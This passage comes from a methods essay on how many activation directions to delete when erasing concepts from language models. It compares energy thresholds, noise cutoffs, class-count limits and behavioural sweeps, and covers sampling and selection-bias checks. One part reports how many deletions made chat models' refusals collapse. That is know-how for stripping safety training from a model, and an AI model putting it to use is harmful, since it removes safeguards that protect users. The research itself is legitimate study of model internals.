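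Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses the rule for the opposite purpose, to choose which directions to protect. The method edits a model's weights to suppress hazardous knowledge, and the edit must leave these directions unchanged because activations on harmless questions lie mostly along them. Energy is a more natural criterion here because the edit does not affect the protected part of an activation, and the unprotected part holds at most 1 − τ of the average squared length.

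The choice of τ still matters a great deal. With 500 harmless questions, protecting 90%, 95% and 99% of the energy took 14%, 27% and 59% of the dimensions on average. In one version of the edit, Granite-4.2-3B scored 35.0%, 41.1% and 47.9% on the MMLU exam at these thresholds, compared with 52.4% before the edit. Higher thresholds also weakened the suppression of hazardous knowledge. In this version τ also sets how many hazardous directions the edit targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protecting more of the energy.

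Ronchetti's formula adds up the σ's without squaring them, which is correct because the paper decomposes the average of hh^T over all tokens, and each singular value of that matrix is already a mean square. Applying the same rule to D requires squaring its singular values first.

Suppose one direction has a mean squared difference of 100, and 100 others have 0.1 each. The first direction holds 91% of the energy, so a 90% rule picks k = 1. Without squaring, the first direction counts as 10 and each of the others as about 0.32, so the same rule picks k = 88. Taking square roots brings the values proportionally closer together, so the unsquared rule never picks a smaller k than the squared one.

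### The elbow and the noise threshold

For the elbow rule, a researcher plots the singular values from largest to smallest and sets k to the number of values before the plot becomes roughly constant. One numerical version uses the k with the largest drop, σk − σk+1. The rule assumes that the spectrum has a few large values followed by a flat tail. Uppaal and colleagues call the rule highly subjective and inaccurate in high dimensions. Jahan uses a similar argument to test at most 20 attention heads, because the heads' importance scores fall sharply over the first few ranks and flatten well before the 30th.

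Random matrix theory offers a less subjective cutoff. It treats D as a low-rank signal plus noise and keeps only the singular values that noise alone would be unlikely to produce. If the noise entries are independent with variance s², the largest singular value they produce with n pairs and d-entry activations is about s(√n + √d). In terms of mean squared differences, a direction therefore counts as signal if

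σi²/n > s²(1 + √(d/n))².

The cutoff falls as the number of pairs grows. For GPT-2 medium, whose activations have 1,024 entries, it is 30.5s² with 50 pairs and 5.9s² with 500. A direction that the rule discards in a small sample may therefore pass in a larger one.

Because noise in real activations is correlated across entries, Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNOT, a method by Donoho, Gavish and Romanov that allows for this. It looks for the cutoff that gives the smallest squared error in reconstructing the signal matrix. They ran it on 50 pairs at each layer, with an upper bound of 10 on the signal's rank. It mostly returned a rank of 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5.

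Uppaal and colleagues used these estimates only to narrow the search for the k that ProFS uses, noting that reconstructing the matrix is a different goal from finding the rank of the toxic subspace. Cross-validation then gave k = 2 for GPT-2 and k = 10 for the four larger models. Ten is twice the largest rank they report from ScreeNOT and equal to the limit they gave ScreeNOT. If the cross-validation also stopped at 10, a larger k might have scored better.

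### The number of classes

*LEACE* proves that removing a concept with c classes requires deleting at most c − 1 directions. This limit assumes that only linear predictors matter and that the directions come from the covariance between activations and labels, so it does not apply to the top singular directions of D.

Shao and colleagues' method has a similar built-in limit on k. Within that limit, they choose the smallest k for which σ₁/σₖ₊₁ > α, where the σ's are the singular values of the covariance matrix between activations and labels, and α is a threshold of at least 1. This assumes that directions with a much smaller covariance than the first are safe to keep.

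Their experiments on tweets show that one extra direction can matter. They trained classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised happy tweets by writers of African American English and by writers of Standard American English, whom they identified from neighbourhood demographics. In the test with equal numbers of happy tweets from each group, the gap was 0.14 before any deletion. When the researchers estimated the directions from only 5,000 labelled tweets, deleting one direction raised the average gap over ten repeats to 0.41, and deleting two lowered it to 0.11. The classifier's accuracy was 76% throughout.

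With two groups, one direction should have been enough. A lack of centring, suggested earlier as the explanation for their word-embedding result, would also explain this one. Without centring, the limit is c directions rather than c − 1, and removing only c − 1 can leave the difference between the groups in place.

### Choosing by the results

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present a method called LEOPARD that also aims to defeat nonlinear classifiers. It searches for a projection after which the activations of the different classes have distributions as similar as possible. They state that no rank is best for all uses of the method, because deleting more removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. (Their rank r is the number of dimensions they keep, so k = d − r.)

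They suggest two ways to choose the number of directions. One is to set a threshold on a measure of erasure, such as a probe's accuracy on validation data, and delete the fewest directions needed to meet it. The other is to plot erasure and usefulness against the rank and look for a plateau or a local optimum.

The LEOPARD results on short biographies show why it makes sense to stop at a plateau. Before the edit, classifiers trained on BERT activations predicted a person's gender with 99.4% accuracy and their profession with 80.0%. The table gives results at two ranks for a version of LEOPARD that applies LEACE first.

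| Dimensions deleted, out of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 618 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 718 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. Deleting another 100 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two percentage points, but lowered profession accuracy by more than eleven.

The threshold strategy is safest when erasure improves steadily with each deletion. It did in these experiments, where Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a new classifier after every edit. A language model's later layers are not retrained, so a deletion can pass the threshold at one k and fail at the next. If the threshold requires the output gap to at least halve, the deletion in the example from "What the mathematics says about deleting one more direction" passes at k = 1, fails at k = 2 and passes again at k = 3.

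A sweep scored on behaviour applies the same idea to the model's output. Let B(k) be the effect that remains after k deletions and C(k) the damage to other abilities. The rule is

k* = the smallest k with B(k) ≤ b and C(k) ≤ c,

where the researcher sets the limits b and c in advance. It assumes that the prompts in the sweep resemble those the model will meet later. Nakamura recommends such a curve for each model, and the cross-validation in ProFS is a related approach. The sweep costs more than the other rules because the researcher has to run the model at every k.

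### The rules on one spectrum

In the earlier example, the mean squared differences along v1, v2 and v3 are 100, 30 and 10, and the output gap is 2.0 before any deletion. The first direction holds 71% of the energy and the first two hold 93%. If we use the square roots of the mean squared differences instead, these shares become 54% and 83%.

| Rule | k | Output gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the energy | 1 | 1.0 |
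| 90% of the energy | 2 | 2.5 |
| 95% of the energy | 3 | 0 |
| 90% of the unsquared singular values | 3 | 0 |
| Largest drop in the singular values | 1 | 1.0 |
| σ1/σk+1 above 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| σ1/σk+1 above 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise threshold, if v3 is no stronger than noise | 2 | 2.5 |
| Classes minus one, deleting v1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Classes minus one, deleting the mean difference | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep for the smallest gap | 3 | 0 |

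The correct 90% rule gives the worst k in this example. The mistaken rule gives the best k only because it deletes more directions, and deleting all three happens to remove everything here. In a real model, deleting every direction with any energy could mean deleting hundreds.

No rule that uses only the singular values can avoid this problem. Suppose damage to other abilities limits the researcher to one or two deletions. With the read-out weights of this example, k = 1 is better because it leaves a gap of 1.0 instead of 2.5. With the weights (0.6, −0.5, 0.25), which an earlier section used for a signed score, the gap is −1.0 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2, so k = 2 is better. The singular values are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them must choose the same k for both and be wrong in one.

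### The count depends on how the matrix is built

Nakamura's matrices hold the differences between a trained chat model and its base model on the same 200 requests. The obvious way to collect them puts the request in a chat format for the trained model and gives the base model plain text. Each difference then includes the effect of the formatting as well as the effect of the training. The table gives the number of directions that hold 95% of the energy, averaged over layers. (The first column is converted from shares of the activation's width.)

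| Model | Formatting not matched | Formatting matched | Matched and centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

Unmatched formatting inflated the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. Comparing a model with itself on contrast pairs avoids this problem, but differences in length, punctuation or layout between the two texts in a pair can also inflate the rank.

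Centring has an even larger effect. Suppose all the differences share a shift that holds 94% of the energy, and 100 other directions hold the remaining 6% equally. Reaching 95% takes 18 directions, the shared one and 17 others. If centring removes the shared direction, reaching 95% of what remains takes 95 directions. The 100 smaller directions are the same in both cases, so the increase from 18 to 95 doesn't mean that the differences became more complicated.

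Nakamura found that lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the uncentred effective rank in the middle layers to 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen. The same Llama activations therefore have an effective rank of about 1, 12 or 78, depending on the threshold and the centring.

The effective rank also depends on the texts. When these were harmless factual questions with matched formatting, Llama's effective rank was about 24 instead of 12. It was about 32 to 35 for matrices of the difference between English and French, or between questions and statements. Nakamura concludes that a low effective rank is common for concepts that a model represents linearly and is not a sign of safety training in particular.

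These ranks would also have been a poor guide to k. With matched formatting, Gemma has the highest effective rank of the three models but needed only one deletion for its refusals to collapse, while Llama has the lowest and needed the most deletions. Three models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but they show that effective rank doesn't reliably predict which models need more deletions.

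### Checks on the sample

Nakamura tested the stability of the uncentred ranks in two ways. The first was a bootstrap, which draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the rank. Nakamura repeated this 200 times per layer, and the ranks varied little. For Llama's layer 16, for example, 95% of the repetitions gave a rank between 13 and 16.

But the full sample gave 17 for that layer, which is outside the range. This happened at eight of the nine layers in the results table. At layer 24 of Qwen, the full sample gave 49, while the bootstrap range was 34 to 38. Nakamura attributes the gap to a known bias. A draw with repeats contains only about 63% of the original pairs, or 126 out of 200, and fewer distinct pairs usually span fewer directions. The narrow ranges therefore show that the estimate varies little from draw to draw, but they are not confidence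 intervals for the rank.

The second check used smaller samples.

| Pairs | Llama, layer 16 | Gemma, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 16 | 22 |
| 200 | 17 | 24 |

The rank nearly doubled between 50 and 100 pairs and then levelled off, which supports Nakamura's view that 200 pairs are enough at these layers. But 200 may not be enough for the centred ranks of 76 to 80, which depend on many weaker directions. Ronchetti's protected subspace was still growing at 500 questions. At the 95% threshold, it took up 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 questions, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. That study decomposed the activations of every token instead of differences between pairs, so its counts are not comparable with Nakamura's, but it shows that a rank measured on 100 texts can rise considerably as more texts are added.

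Averages over layers can also hide large differences between them. Qwen's average effective rank was 16, but the three layers in the bootstrap table had ranks of 5, 19 and 49. Using a single k near this average for all layers would remove many more directions than the effective rank at the first of these layers and far fewer at the last.

### The best k looks better than it is

A sweep has its own source of error, because picking the best of several noisy results favours the ones that were lucky. Suppose eight values of k are equally good, and each reduces the rate of stereotyped answers to exactly 0.5. A researcher tests each value on its own 100 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

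√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

On average, the lowest of eight independent results like these falls about 1.42 standard errors below the true value. The winning k will therefore appear to give a rate of about 0.43, 7 points better than its true rate. Using 400 prompts for each k halves this error.

Using the same prompts for every k also reduces the error, because an easy set of prompts makes the results look better for every k. If ρ is the correlation between the measured rates, the error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 3.6 points. The error is also smaller when one value of k really is much better than the rest.

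Picking the best of many settings can exaggerate a small gain. In the language-identity experiment, the best of 37 settings raised the share of correct answers in the right language by 1.6 points, measured on 2,750 answers. If all 37 settings had been no better than leaving the model alone, and their errors had been independent, the best would still have looked about 2 points better on average. The settings were all tested on the same problems, so the exaggeration was probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain.

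### A defensible procedure

Before running the sweep, the researcher should settle how to build the difference matrix and the success criteria described in the previous section. Otherwise it is easy to choose the centring or threshold that makes the result look best. The researcher should use a signed score wherever the effect could reverse.

The researcher should then split the data into three parts: pairs for finding the directions, prompts for choosing k, and prompts for measuring the final result. Jahan, who used WinoBias for every stage, says that a full evaluation needs separate data. Sentences built from the same template should stay in the same part, or the final prompts will be near copies of those used to choose k.

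The sweep should include every small k, such as 0 to 5, and then continue in wider steps. A sweep that jumps from 1 to 10 could miss a rebound between them. At each k, the researcher should also delete several random subspaces, including some large enough to remove as much of the activation's squared length as the singular directions do. In the same runs, the researcher should measure side effects, including changes in perplexity, other biases, and how often the model gives a valid answer.

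A reasonable choice is the smallest k that meets all the conditions and whose neighbours also meet them. If k = 3 works but k = 2 and k = 4 don't, the result may be due to chance or to a cancellation that a small change in the prompts would disrupt. The researcher then tests the chosen k once on the final prompts and reports that result with the whole curve from the sweep.

Choosing k beforehand also means that fewer random subspaces are needed for comparison. If the singular directions are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random subspaces on the final prompts. Testing all eight values of k at the same overall standard would take 159 random subspaces for each value, because the threshold for each test would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 160.

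Finally, the researcher should repeat the process with new pairs, other kinds of prompts and other layers. The repeats may give different numbers of directions, such as 3, 5 and 8. If all of these work on every set of prompts, the researcher has found a plateau and can report the range. If no single number works on every set, the researcher should publish the curves without reporting a rank.
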